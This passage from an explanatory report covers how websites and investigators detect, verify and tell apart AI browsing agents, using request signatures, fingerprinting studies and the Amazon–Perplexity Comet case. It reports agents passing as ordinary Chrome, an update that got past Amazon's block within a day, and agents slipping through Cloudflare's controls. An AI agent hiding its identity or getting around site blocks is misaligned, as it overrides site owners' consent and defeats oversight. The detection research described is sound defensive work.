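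The investigator should also confirm that a saved key is the right one. The `keyid` is a hash of the key, so anyone can recalculate it and compare. A match shows that the request refers to this key, but not that OpenAI ever published it. A dishonest shop could invent a key, sign a false request with it and forge a copy of OpenAI's directory. Copies of the key from people outside the dispute guard against this. At least two exist for the 2025 key, since SeatGeek also printed it. A shop can also save the directory along with its daily copies of operators' IP lists, and give an outsider a hash of what it saved.

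Signature-checking software normally compares `expires` with the present time and rejects an expired signature. When the request is used as evidence, `expires` needs to be compared with the time the request arrived instead.

Sites that never changed their logging settings may have only the CDN's conclusion. Cloudflare's *cf.bot_management.signed_agent* describes a true-or-false field available to customers with an Enterprise plan and bot management. A true value shows that Cloudflare recognised a known, signed agent, but nobody can use it to repeat the check or find out which components the signature covered.

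A value of false is even harder to interpret. Cloudflare asks signers to register their key directories and approves them before it treats their requests as verified. A request from an agent with a valid signature but no registration could therefore have a value of false.

### Protection against invented log lines

Signatures can also protect an agent operator from a dishonest website. Suppose the kettle shop accuses OpenAI's cloud browser of opening a customer's order history, and produces a log line for GET /account/orders. An ordinary log line proves little, because the shop could have made it up. But the shop doesn't have OpenAI's private key, so it can't create a signature for that page. If the line includes a valid signature that covers the method and path, OpenAI would have to argue that someone stole its key or replayed a request its agent really made.

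This works only because the two sides hold different keys. In some systems both sides share the same secret, so either can produce a valid code. Meunier and Major forbid shared secrets in Web Bot Auth, partly because a shared secret makes it impossible to show which side created a message.

The signature protects only the components it covers. If the agent signs only the host name, the shop could copy the headers of a genuine request for kettle A onto an invented log line for the order history, and the signature would still match. If the signature also covers the method and path, the shop could still copy a genuine line ten times and complain of heavy traffic, though the repeated nonce would make that suspicious. The shop could also change the status code or the body of a submitted form. Agent operators who fear false accusations therefore have a reason to cover more than the draft requires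 and to include a nonce.

A missing signature can also help an operator that signs every request. OpenAI states that each request from its cloud browser includes the three headers. If the shop's log shows signatures on a dozen lines from the visit but not on the disputed one, the shop needs to explain why. OpenAI also notes that at launch its cloud browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, which would be another reason to doubt the accusation. But a proxy can remove the headers, and many logs never record them, so an unsigned line in an ordinary log doesn't show that the shop invented it.

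A signature in the operator's own files is much weaker evidence. The operator can sign a request at any time without sending it, so the signature doesn't prove that the agent visited the shop.

### Who signs and who checks

Web Bot Auth is already in use, although it is not yet a standard. DataDome, which sells bot defences, reports that OpenAI began signing its agent's requests on 25 July 2025. OpenAI says that Akamai, Cloudflare, the security company HUMAN and the hosting company Vercel now check these signatures automatically. Vercel confirms in its own announcement that it does this kind of check.

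Fingerprint's *Web Bot Auth* also lists AWS among the companies that support the method, and Browserbase and the agent company Manus among those that sign their requests. Edge Network, another vendor, calls adoption "early and uneven" and reports that Google signs its browsing agent's requests but not Googlebot's indexing requests. An unsigned Googlebot request is therefore normal, and the investigator has to verify it through IP addresses and DNS.

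The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, set up a working group for Web Bot Auth in October 2025. The group planned to send its main specification for final review in April 2026, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*. It adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on 1 September 2026. The draft can still change, so an investigator should note which version the agent and the website used on the date of the visit.

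Cloudflare has also changed its labels. In August 2025 it separated "verified bots", which mostly served a single operator, from "signed agents", which users direct and which identify themselves by signature. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, signed agents have counted as verified since 1 July 2026. A chart of verified traffic could therefore jump on that date even if the same agents kept visiting at the same rate. A separate label now distinguishes "direct" bots, which only one operator can use, from "intermediary" services such as ChatGPT's agent.

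Under Cloudflare's current definition, a bot can be "verified" through signed requests, a published list of IP addresses with a stable user-agent string, or reverse DNS. It must also behave acceptably, for instance by keeping its request rate reasonable. The label "verified" in a log therefore doesn't establish that a request was signed unless the reader also knows which method Cloudflare used for that bot.

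Cloudflare warns that a website may trust the operator of an intermediary service without trusting every user behind it. Cloudflare is experimenting with a header that would pass on information about the end user. The header could eventually help connect a signed request to a particular customer, which the signature alone can't do.

### Objections

Signing is voluntary, so it does little against an agent that wants to stay hidden. Meunier and Major acknowledge that the protocol "targets honest clients". An operator can also abandon an address with a bad reputation and start again under a new one. The working group's charter excludes methods for telling unsigned bots from people. Supporters answer that honest operators need protection from impostors, and the forged crawlers GreyNoise found show that impersonation happens. But a website can reject unsigned requests that claim to come from an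 operator only if that operator signs all its requests.

Many participants doubted the plan when the working group met in Montréal in November 2025. According to the minutes from the IETF (2025), Daniel Gillmor suggested that if bots and websites keep trying to outwit each other anyway, the overall effect would be a fast lane for well-resourced providers. Alissa Cooper questioned whether identity is a good proxy for behaviour, and worried more about independent good actors with few resources than about commercial ones. Meunier replied that the aim was to get bots fair access to the internet. Mark Nottingham, who had made the original case for the work, acknowledged a risk of centralisation, because reputations build up over time and favour established bots.

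The charge of gatekeeping is partly about Cloudflare. Agent Community complained in August 2025 that operators had to apply to Cloudflare, meet its policy and reach a minimum traffic volume before websites would widely trust their signatures. Cloudflare responded by proposing an open format for lists of agents' key addresses, which anyone could publish and any website could import. In August 2026, Cloudflare also began showing applicants the status of their submissions and the reasons for its decisions, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic*.

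Anyone with a domain can publish a key, and any website can use it to check signatures, as SeatGeek does, so the protocol doesn't depend on Cloudflare. The gatekeeping objection is stronger in practice, because most shops will rely on the label their CDN provides. That reliance also affects evidence, since a log that keeps only the labels of approved bots may not record a small operator's valid signature.

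Eric Rescorla objected at the same meeting on privacy grounds. He argued that anonymous browsing is good and that the group should ask how to protect sites from heavy traffic, which doesn't require recognising particular bots. Gillmor gave the example of a consumer organisation whose bot checks what prices an anonymous shopper sees. If websites required signatures, the bot would have to identify itself, and a shop could show it different prices or block it.

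Meunier and Major argue that signing remains optional, and that a website can infer nothing about a visitor from a missing signature and has no new grounds to treat that visitor differently. They also advise against keys that belong to one person, because websites could use them to track that person. Websites can still refuse unsigned visitors, so whether signing stays optional in practice depends on them. The group's July 2026 agenda included a draft by Rescorla on anonymous bot authentication (IETF, 2026). If websites accepted bots that authenticated anonymously, the bots would gain privacy, but the websites' logs would contain less evidence of whose agent had visited.

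## Recognising an agent that looks like an ordinary browser

Suppose the shop's log shows a visit to both kettle pages from a home internet address, with Chrome's user-agent string and no signature. The visitor could be a customer, or a local agent such as Comet working in a customer's browser. To tell which, the shop has to look at other traces, such as how the visitor's software opened the connection and how the mouse moved, but an ordinary log doesn't record the most revealing ones.

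### Traces of an undeclared agent

| Layer | Examples | Where a site can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Request timing | Gaps between pages, length of the visit | Any access log, usually to the nearest second |
| TLS handshake | Encryption options the client offers, and their order | The machine that ends the encrypted connection, normally the CDN; ordinary access logs leave it out |
| HTTP headers | Preferred language, browser brand, reason for the request | The combined log format keeps only the referrer and user-agent string; the site has to add the others |
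| Browser traits | Screen size, fonts, time zone, number of processor cores | A script on the page, installed before the visit |
| Behaviour | Typing, scrolling, mouse movement | A script on the page, installed before the visit |

An agent usually sends what it finds on a page to a model and waits for instructions, so its requests may arrive in bursts with pauses between them. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded six agents on a test website. ChatGPT's agent worked in short bursts separated by long pauses, and seven of its 30 runs took about 700 seconds, much longer than the others. Claude's agent was fast and regular, while Gemini's was slow and regular. These patterns depend on the task, the model and the website, and human visitors also leave long gaps, for example when they stop to answer the phone.

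Before requesting a page over an encrypted connection, a client starts a TLS handshake by sending a ClientHello, which lists the encryption methods it supports ("cipher suites") and optional features ("extensions"). Different programs send different lists, and JA3 and JA4 are two common ways to summarise them. JA3 hashes the protocol version, the cipher suites, the extensions and some settings for elliptic-curve cryptography. Chrome now shuffles the order of these extensions, so one copy of Chrome can produce a new JA3 value with each connection, and an investigator who counted JA3 values would overcount the visitors. JA4 sorts the extensions first, which keeps the value stable.

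Neither value identifies an agent by itself, because many programs can share one TLS fingerprint. These fingerprints are most useful when they contradict the user-agent string, for example when the string names Chrome but the handshake is that of a simple download program. Comet and many other agents use Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome, so there may be no contradiction. In Kang and colleagues' data, most of the agents' connections had JA4 values that began with the same ten characters.

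The handshake can also reflect the computer more than the software. The six agents fell into two groups by the order of their cipher suites. Chromium chooses that order according to whether the processor speeds up a particular encryption method, so an agent could change groups when its operator moves it to a different server. On some office networks, a security product opens and re-encrypts employees' traffic, so the website receives that product's handshake instead of the browser's.

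Four of the six agents sent an HTTP header that included "HeadlessChrome" as the browser's brand in 93% to 100% of their requests. The same four almost never sent a preferred language. A headless browser runs without a visible window, which is unusual for a shopper but does not prove that the visitor is an AI agent, because programmers also use headless browsers to test websites.

Browser Use broke Kang and colleagues' rules for the Sec-Fetch headers, which describe the reason for a request, on 89% of its requests. They call header combinations that break these rules impossible in a real browser, but one rule is too strict. It flags page requests that lack the header marking a user's click, which ordinary browsers also omit when a script opens the page.

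### What a bot score is

Bot management software turns traces like these into a score. Wang and colleagues describe commercial products that combine rules, patterns, machine learning, challenges and traps for bots. Cloudflare's scores run from 1 to 99, and a low score suggests automation.

The log line records an observed request, but the bot score beside it is the vendor's judgement, which depends on which traces the vendor collected, how it weighed them and which past visitors it learned from. Another vendor could score the same request differently, and so could the same vendor after an update.

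A score of 12 can be read as an 88% chance of a bot only if someone has checked the scores against known visitors on a site with a similar mix of visitors. The score also covers all automation, so Comet, a price-monitoring script and a site owner's own testing tool could each get a 12. In a report, the accurate wording is "Cloudflare's software gave this request a score of 12", and any opinion that a bot sent the request needs separate support.

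### FP-Agent's test of seven agents

In *FP-Agent* (May 2026), Wang and colleagues tested how well browser traits and behaviour identify agents under favourable conditions. They built a website where visitors could book a flight, put three cheap keyboards in a basket or post a summary in a forum. Each visitor received a separate copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew who had made each visit.

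Atlas, ChatGPT's agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus (a cloud agent from Meta), Browser Use and Skyvern each made 1,000 visits. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers, which produced 546 recordings. The researchers converted each recording into 418 measurements of the browser and 50 of behaviour. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest.

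They report the results as F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the classifier's "Comet" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of real Comet visits that it labels "Comet". Suppose a test includes 100 Comet visits, and the classifier applies the label to 90 visits, 72 of them correctly. Its precision is 72 ÷ 90 = 0.80 and its recall is 72 ÷ 100 = 0.72, so

F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.72 ÷ (0.80 + 0.72) = 0.76.

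An F1 of 1 means the classifier made no mistakes, and an F1 of 0 means it never identified Comet correctly. A study with several kinds of visitor can calculate F1 for each and average the scores.

With all seven agents and the students included, F1 was 0.82 for browser traits, 0.999 for behaviour and 1.000 for both together.

Browser traits did worse mainly because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome produced identical fingerprints on the same Mac. Most of these traits describe the computer, which a local agent shares with its user. The classifier never confused these agents with the students, partly because the students used other machines, and Wang and colleagues warn that agents' and users' fingerprints could well overlap in practice. The shop has to separate a customer from an agent in that customer's own browser, so 0.82 is probably too high an estimate for its case.

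Cloud agents were easier to recognise by their traits. ChatGPT's agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri. It sometimes reported running on a Mac but pasted text with Ctrl+V, the Windows and Linux shortcut, instead of Cmd+V.

Typing and mouse movement clearly distinguished the agents from the students. The students left an average of 120 milliseconds between keys, with a lot of variation, while the agents that typed left less than 10. Comet, Atlas and ChatGPT's agent pasted their text instead. Claude for Chrome normally filled a text box in one step, but it switched to individual keystrokes when instructed to type in the forum task. Every agent's pointer jumped from place to place, while the students' pointers left a curved trail.

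Scrolling was less clear-cut. All the agents scrolled in jumps, but ChatGPT's agent scrolled further and for longer than the students did on average.

Some people would also fail these tests. A customer on a phone leaves no mouse trail, and one who uses a password manager can fill in a login form without typing. Students completing assigned tasks for course credit are a narrow sample of the people who visit a shop.

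The classifier did much worse when the researchers trained it on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third. With behaviour alone, F1 fell to 0.80 on the forum, 0.74 on shopping and 0.63 on flights. Adding browser traits brought it back to between 0.93 and 0.97. However, the local agents ran on the same few computers in training and testing, so the traits may have helped the classifier recognise those computers. Most of a shop's visitors will use computers that no researcher has recorded, so the behaviour-only figures are the more cautious guide.

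The classifier also needed about three minutes of behaviour before its accuracy levelled off, or about one minute when it could use browser traits as well. An agent that opens two kettle pages and leaves without typing gives a site much less behaviour to analyse.

### What Cloudflare's free tools stopped

Cloudflare detected one agent of seven in a test of two controls from its free plan. One control blocks particular AI bots by rule, and the other blocks AI bots in general. Wang and colleagues turned both on and sent each agent to do the three tasks, and only Manus failed to get through. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it by its declared identity rather than its behaviour.

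Cloudflare blocked some requests connected with three of the other agents, but all three still completed their tasks. During visits by Claude for Chrome and Comet, it blocked requests under the names ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User. These requests came from IP addresses belonging to the providers' servers, while the browser on the researchers' own computer went on to finish the task. For ChatGPT's agent, Cloudflare blocked some ChatGPT-User requests.

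Comet may have received a page under Chrome's name a moment after Cloudflare blocked Perplexity-User, so a site owner who sees the block in the log could easily conclude, wrongly, that Perplexity's agent never got the page. The blocked request can also help identify Comet. If Perplexity-User requests kettle A's page within seconds of an apparently ordinary Chrome visit to it, the Chrome visitor may well have been using Comet. Another Perplexity user may have asked about the same kettle by coincidence, but that is less likely on a page that few people visit.

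The experiment shows that tools which mainly recognise declared bots will miss most agents that use a browser. It did not test Cloudflare's paid product that scores every request, so it doesn't measure how often its scores miss agents.

### MARK's test of the network layers

FP-Agent did not use the TLS handshake or HTTP headers, but Kang and colleagues added both in a system called MARK. Their server handled the encrypted connections itself, so it could record each handshake and every header. The behaviour data came from a script in each page, and a site that wants the same data has to add one. The paper describes MARK as needing no client-side instrumentation, which is true in the sense that visitors install nothing.

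Six agents each made 30 runs through seven pages. The researchers also recorded 30 people and 30 runs by each of three conventional crawlers. Some pages had deliberate obstacles, such as a button that appeared only when the mouse was over a panel. The table gives the F1 score for each kind of visitor when the classifier used only one layer.

| Visitor | Timing | TLS | HTTP headers | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
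| AutoGen | 0.716 | 0.565 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Browser Use | 0.750 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT's agent | 0.949 | 0.462 | 0.439 | 1.000 |
| Claude's agent | 0.903 | 0.484 | 0.556 | 1.000 |
| Gemini's agent | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Skyvern | 0.793 | 0.984 | 0.966 | 1.000 |
| People | 0.542 | 0.966 | 0.952 | 1.000 |
| Three crawlers | 0.984 to 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | No data |
| Average | 0.852 | 0.744 | 0.790 | 1.000 |

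The zeros mean that the classifier correctly identified no runs by Gemini's agent from TLS data alone or headers alone. The network traces of Gemini's, Claude's and ChatGPT's agents were almost identical. The three crawlers raise the averages because their very different network software makes them easy to recognise. For the six agents alone, the average is about 0.58 for TLS and 0.66 for headers.

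Kang and colleagues suggest that the three companies' agents may share infrastructure, which would explain their similar network traces. The researchers' own set-up could also explain the similarity. They list Claude's agent as a model and a version of Anthropic's computer-use tool for developers, and a developer who uses that tool normally supplies the browser. If the researchers ran all three agents in the same kind of browser, the traces would be alike, and the results would not apply to the browsers that these companies host, such as ChatGPT's cloud browser.

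The good network scores for people are also doubtful. All 30 participants used the researchers' laptop to keep their addresses out of the log, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that laptop. When the researchers removed the features most likely to reveal the source of the traffic, the TLS score for people fell from 0.966 to 0.836. The average score fell to 0.711 for TLS and 0.741 for headers.

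The perfect behaviour score is partly due to these particular pages. The behaviour data included which pages a visitor had opened, and Claude's, Gemini's and ChatGPT's agents and Skyvern all skipped the last page in every run. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that required the mouse to be over the panel, a difference that would not appear on a kettle page without such a button.

A real site may need to decide whether a visitor is an agent before the visitor has done much. With all the layers combined, F1 passed 0.6 after three requests. TLS and headers contributed most to detection at first, and behaviour helped more as the visit went on.

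In both studies, each classifier could assign only the labels it was trained on, so it would label a new agent as one it already had a label for. A "Comet" label from FP-Agent would mean that the visit resembled Comet more than it resembled the other six agents or the students. Neither study trained a classifier on one version of an agent and tested it on a later one, although ChatGPT's agent changed its browser fingerprint during the FP-Agent experiment. Both used websites that the researchers controlled, and the agents made little attempt to pass as people.

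### How often a flag is right

When agents are rare, about half the sessions flagged by even an accurate detector can be human. Suppose a shop has one million sessions, 1% of them by agents, and its software detects 95% of the agent sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. It would flag 9,500 agent sessions and 9,900 human sessions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
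| People | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| All sessions | 19,400 | 980,600 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 19,400 flags (49%) are correct, so if the shop accused every flagged customer of using an agent, it would be wrong slightly more than half the time. The software classifies almost 99% of all sessions correctly, but mainly because most visitors are people and it does not flag them.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common agents are. If agents made 10% of the sessions, the same software would raise 95,000 correct flags and 9,000 false ones, so 91% of its flags would be correct. A shop usually doesn't know the true share of agents, because it can't count them without detecting them.

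Fewer false alarms would help just as much. With agents at 1% again, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce only 990 false flags, and 91% of all flags would be right. But proving such a low rate takes thousands of human sessions. FP-Agent's test set included about 109 human recordings (20% of 546), and the classifier that used traits and behaviour together made no mistakes on them. A classifier with a real false-alarm rate of 2.7% would make no mistakes on 109 independent human recordings about one time in 20. For the 30 people in the MARK study, the equivalent rate is 9.5%. Neither perfect score therefore rules out the 1% false-alarm rate in the example.

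A second sign can make a flag much stronger if the two signs are independent. If the shop applied another test with the same error rates to the flagged sessions, it would flag 9,025 of the agents again but only 99 of the people, so 99% of the sessions with two flags would come from agents. Real signs are seldom so independent. A customer with a disability who controls the browser through other software might look unusual in both typing and mouse movement, and counting these as separate signs would overstate the evidence that the customer is an agent.

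### How Amazon identified Comet

Amazon sued Perplexity over an agent that sent Chrome's user-agent string. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) says Amazon first identified the agent of Perplexity's Comet browser in its store shortly before early August 2025. Perplexity had released Comet in July. According to the complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, engineers spent significant time on "a forensic analysis of network traffic and browser data" to separate the agent's "browser fingerprint" from ordinary customers' activity.

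Neither the letter nor the passages that PPC Land quotes identify any trait that set Comet apart. Amazon had a practical reason to keep the traits private, since Perplexity could have changed them. But without them, outsiders can't repeat the analysis or work out how many ordinary customers share the fingerprint. Amazon could have checked the fingerprint by running Comet in its own accounts, as the researchers did with their agents, but the letter doesn't mention doing this.

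On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it. This episode offers some indirect support for the fingerprint, which must have been fairly accurate if the barrier stopped Comet users and few other people. Amazon also treats the quick update as proof of deliberate evasion. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the user-agent string of Comet's agent after the block, and the update's timing is not direct evidence of its purpose. In 2025 Cloudflare had also accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers.

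In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the evidence in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026). It included the hours Amazon's employees spent on tools to detect and block Comet, declarations that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery method, and an expert's declaration on security risks. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's. The discussion covers the cost and harm of Comet's visits, not how Amazon recognised them.

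That method mattered less because Perplexity did not base its appeal on a claim that Amazon had identified the wrong browser. Perplexity acknowledged that its agent, the Assistant, can shop on sites such as Amazon's at a user's direction, and that its servers receive data from Amazon's pages as screenshots from the user's computer. But it denied that this amounted to Perplexity accessing Amazon's computers. In its November 2025 response, summarised by MLex (2025), Perplexity said that login data belongs to users and never reaches its servers.

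According to Smith, the core of the dispute is Perplexity's decision not to use "a user-agent string" that would reveal an active agent. The complaint alleges that Comet sent Chrome's string instead. Other browsers also send Chrome's string for compatibility, as Educated Guesswork points out, so a shared string is weak evidence of intent. Perplexity could still have added a separate marker for the agent.

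### The March injunction

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continued. The order rested on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main US law against hacking) and a similar California law. Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and had received private account information. The federal law also requires a loss of at least $5,000. Amazon had "essentially undisputed evidence" of spending much more than that on its response, including on detecting and blocking Comet.

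Chesney relied on an earlier case in which Facebook sued Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's social media contacts in one place. In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that users' consent was not enough once Facebook had expressly withdrawn permission (PPC Land, 2026). Amazon had contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025 and sent its formal letter in October.

The order also required Perplexity to destroy the customer data it had obtained through the agent. Chesney refused Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), the courts suspended the injunction during the appeal, so it never took effect.

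### The Ninth Circuit's decision

On 4 August 2026 three judges cancelled the injunction. They asked who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court treats access as entering a system or part of one. The law applies to a person or company that gains access, and the judges considered Comet's agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They concluded that the user gained access with the tool's help, and that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

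The judges found that neither side's main precedent fit the case exactly. In the Power Ventures case, the court had assumed access without discussing it. Perplexity preferred a case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to users, but Comet's agent appears to do more than that.

The judges also applied a rule that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could expose Comet's users to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

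The decision covers only access under the two computer laws, on the evidence so far. It leaves open whether Perplexity could control the agent in a way that would count as access, and whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. The judges sent the case back to Chesney's court.

Later that month, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

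### Whether a user's agent acts as the user

Perplexity argues more broadly that people may get help with shopping from software as well as from other people. CX Dive quotes Perplexity's complaint that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". In court, Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at checkout. In this argument, the user decides what to buy, and the Assistant has no intent beyond the user's directions. Perplexity argued in its April brief that an agent shopping at Amazon acts no differently from a person visiting with a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

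Educated Guesswork describes an agent that shares the user's cookies and passwords as "basically the user" from the website's side. EFF, a digital rights group, told the court that only the browser communicates with Amazon's servers. The judges adopted this description as the clearest account of the system.

Amazon objects that Comet's agent, unlike Safari, chooses products and moves through a shop by itself, following instructions from Perplexity's servers. Amazon therefore considers Perplexity responsible for what the agent does. This is a serious point, because a user who asks for a cheap kettle has not chosen each click that follows. But the company that supplies the instructions isn't necessarily the one that enters the website, and the judges decided only the question of entry.

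Where the browser runs could therefore matter in later cases. With a cloud agent, the provider's machines send the requests to the website, so a court could not find that the provider never contacted it. The Ninth Circuit has not decided such a case, but if one arises, a log line showing the provider's egress address could be important evidence.

Amazon can still set rules for its customers through its terms of service, as Smith notes. To enforce a ban on agents against a particular customer, it would need evidence that an agent rather than the customer made the disputed clicks. The account name, cookie and IP address would be the same either way, so the evidence would have to come from behaviour, a fingerprint specific to the agent or the records of the company that runs the agent.

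## Separating agents that share addresses, browsers or keys

A valid signature can show that both kettle requests came from ChatGPT's cloud browser, but not whether they were made for one customer or two. The egress address, browser and signing key could be the same in either case, so the shop has to find something that differs between runs.

### Why many agents can look like one

A cloud agent provider sends its agents' traffic through a limited pool of egress addresses. Several runs may use one address at the same time, and a new run may get it seconds after another has finished. The address can identify the provider, but it rarely separates one user's agent from another's.

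Hosted-browser companies make it harder to tell agents apart. Browserbase, for example, reports hundreds of enterprise customers in *Billions of agents, one internet*, so an investigator who traces a request to a browser run by Browserbase still doesn't know which customer controlled it.

Browser traits may not distinguish one agent from another, because a hosting company can start every browser from the same image, a saved copy of the operating system, fonts and browser. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, reports that browsers rented from Browserbase and its competitor Hyperbrowser typically look like standard Chromium. Kang and colleagues found that the network traits of Claude's, Gemini's and ChatGPT's agents can look alike, so even agents from rival companies may be hard to tell apart.

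Signatures can also fail to separate agents when a platform signs for its customers. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for Browserbase Verified* lists one key directory for all of Browserbase.

Local agents share addresses too. An office router usually gives employees' devices one public address, and mobile carriers and VPN services do the same for their customers. An agent in one employee's browser then has the same address as a colleague who is shopping online without an agent.

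Residential proxies send traffic through ordinary home connections, so an agent may share an IP address with a household that has never used an agent. A proxy customer can also spread one task across many home connections. In a lawsuit against Perplexity and three companies that collect search results, Reddit (2025) quotes the founder of SerpApi, one of the three, describing fake browsers with many IP addresses that Google takes for normal users.

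### One run that looks like several visitors

A single run can appear in the logs under several IP addresses. A laptop may move from home Wi-Fi to a phone's connection halfway through a task. Many home connections have both an IPv4 and an IPv6 address, and a browser can switch between them, which leaves two unrelated-looking addresses in the log. Some cloud providers and proxies use a new address for each connection.

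Two programs may also work on the same task, as Comet's browser and Perplexity-User did in Wang and colleagues' test. Counting them as two visitors overstates the traffic.

### What can tell runs apart

| Identifier | What a match supports | Main weakness | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account login | The same customer account | Several people or agents can use one account | The site |
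| Session cookie | The same browser storage, even from a new address | Cloud browsers may start without cookies, and cookies can be copied | The site, if it logs cookies |
| Source port with exact time | The same connection | Routers soon reuse ports | The CDN or site has the port; the host, office or carrier knows whose connection it was |
| Reused encrypted session | The same client software, even from a new address | Ordinary logs don't identify the session | The machine that ends the encrypted connection, normally the CDN |
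| Navigation order | One visitor following a sensible path | Other visitors follow the same links | The site |
| Page address issued to one visitor | A link that came from that visitor's copy of the page | The visitor may pass it on | The site, if it prepared such addresses |

A session cookie is usually the most useful of these, because the site sets it and can make it unique. Requests with the same cookie very probably came from the same browser, but different cookies are weaker evidence of different agents, since one agent may open a second browser or clear its storage. A page script can separate activity within one browser. Kang and colleagues used a script that gave each tab its own identifier, which would distinguish two tabs with the same cookie.

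Neither a cookie nor a login separates a local agent from its user.

A source port is a number that accompanies the client's address on each connection. When many devices share one address, the router gives their connections different ports and keeps track of which device is using each. A log line with the address, port and exact time therefore points to one connection, and the office or carrier may be able to look up the device. The time must be accurate, because if the shop's clock runs 90 seconds slow, another customer may have had that port at the time the shop reports. The combined log format omits the port, and an origin server behind a CDN receives the CDN's port instead of the visitor's.

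The port can help even if the carrier never answers. Modern browsers send many requests to a site over one connection, so log lines a few seconds apart with the same address and port probably came from one browser. This inference is unreliable if a proxy combines several people's requests into one connection.

A resumed TLS session can link visits from different addresses. After a full handshake, the server may give the client a ticket that shortens the next handshake. If a client presents that ticket from a new address an hour later, it is almost certainly the same software, because the ticket is secret. Some servers can log whether a client resumed a session, but that doesn't identify the earlier connection. This method is of little use when each run starts in a fresh browser, which has no ticket to present.

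Navigation order is weaker evidence that two requests came from the same agent when the page is busy. Suppose ChatGPT's agents independently open kettle B's page six times an hour. The chance that at least one opens it in the minute after a request for kettle A is 1 − e^(−6/60), or about 10%, so the second request could well come from another customer's agent. If they open the page only once a day, the chance is about 0.07%.

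### Links issued to one visitor

The shop can remove most of that doubt by adding a long random code to the links it gives each visitor. Nobody could guess the code, so a request that contains it must come from someone who obtained the link, directly or indirectly. In Comet's case, if Perplexity-User requested a link that the shop had issued to a Chrome visitor moments earlier, coincidence would no longer be a reasonable explanation.

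The link could still have reached someone else without the agent's help. The user might have pasted it into a chat, or the browser might have reported it to its maker. Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026) describes a lawsuit, filed on 27 November, in which two users allege that Comet sends Perplexity the full address of every page they visit, even before they open the assistant. Chen (2026) reports in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* that the case depends on whether the browser's history-access setting works.

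No court has tested these claims, and a browser that reports a page's address hasn't necessarily caused a server to fetch the page. But if the allegation is correct, Perplexity could hold a visitor's unique link even if no agent had done anything. A later request for that link would connect the two visitors but wouldn't show that both belonged to the same run.

### An invented log with two runs

In this example, all five requests have valid signatures from ChatGPT's cloud browser. The shop logs cookies, and its CDN logs source ports.

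| Time | Egress address | Port | Page | Cookie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:22:01 | 203.0.113.24 | 41022 | /kettles | None; the shop sets K7 |
| 14:22:03 | 203.0.113.24 | 52210 | /kettles | None; the shop sets M2 |
| 14:22:07 | 203.0.113.24 | 41022 | /kettles/model-a | K7 |
| 14:22:09 | 203.0.113.24 | 52210 | /kettles/model-b | M2 |
| 14:23:40 | 203.0.113.77 | 38114 | /delivery | K7 |

The cookies suggest that one browser opened the list, kettle A and the delivery terms, changing address partway through, while another opened the list and kettle B. The ports are consistent with this for the first four requests. Grouping the requests by address would instead suggest that one agent compared the kettles and another read the delivery terms.

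The shop can get this far alone, but it can't tell whether two customers were involved. One customer could have started two runs, or one run could have used two browsers. OpenAI would have to consult its own records to find out.

If the agent used a rented browser, the company hosting it may hold the missing record. Contrary Research, which studies private technology companies, lists session logging among the features of Browserbase, one such host. A useful request gives the egress address, source port, exact time and time zone, page address, and any signature. The shop should send it early, because the host may delete its records too.

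### The scanner named ARWP

hrbrmstr (2026), in *A Scanner Named ARWP*, followed a split trail to the host but could not identify the person behind it. At 23:12 UTC on 25 August 2026, a visitor calling itself "arwp-scanner/0.1" began requesting files from hrbrmstr's website. It made 56 requests from eight IP addresses, in eight sweeps of the same seven pages and files. The scanner works through a fixed checklist, so it isn't a browsing agent as defined here, but an agent on the same machines would pose the same problem.

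Each sweep began with a request for robots.txt and ended with one for /ai/site-profile.json, a file in which a site can describe itself to AI agents. The site had no such file and returned a 404. hrbrmstr's automated daily report described the scanner as looking for WordPress, a common program for running websites, but this was a guess based on the scanner's name. The report included only 14 of the requests because it covers a selection of the traffic.

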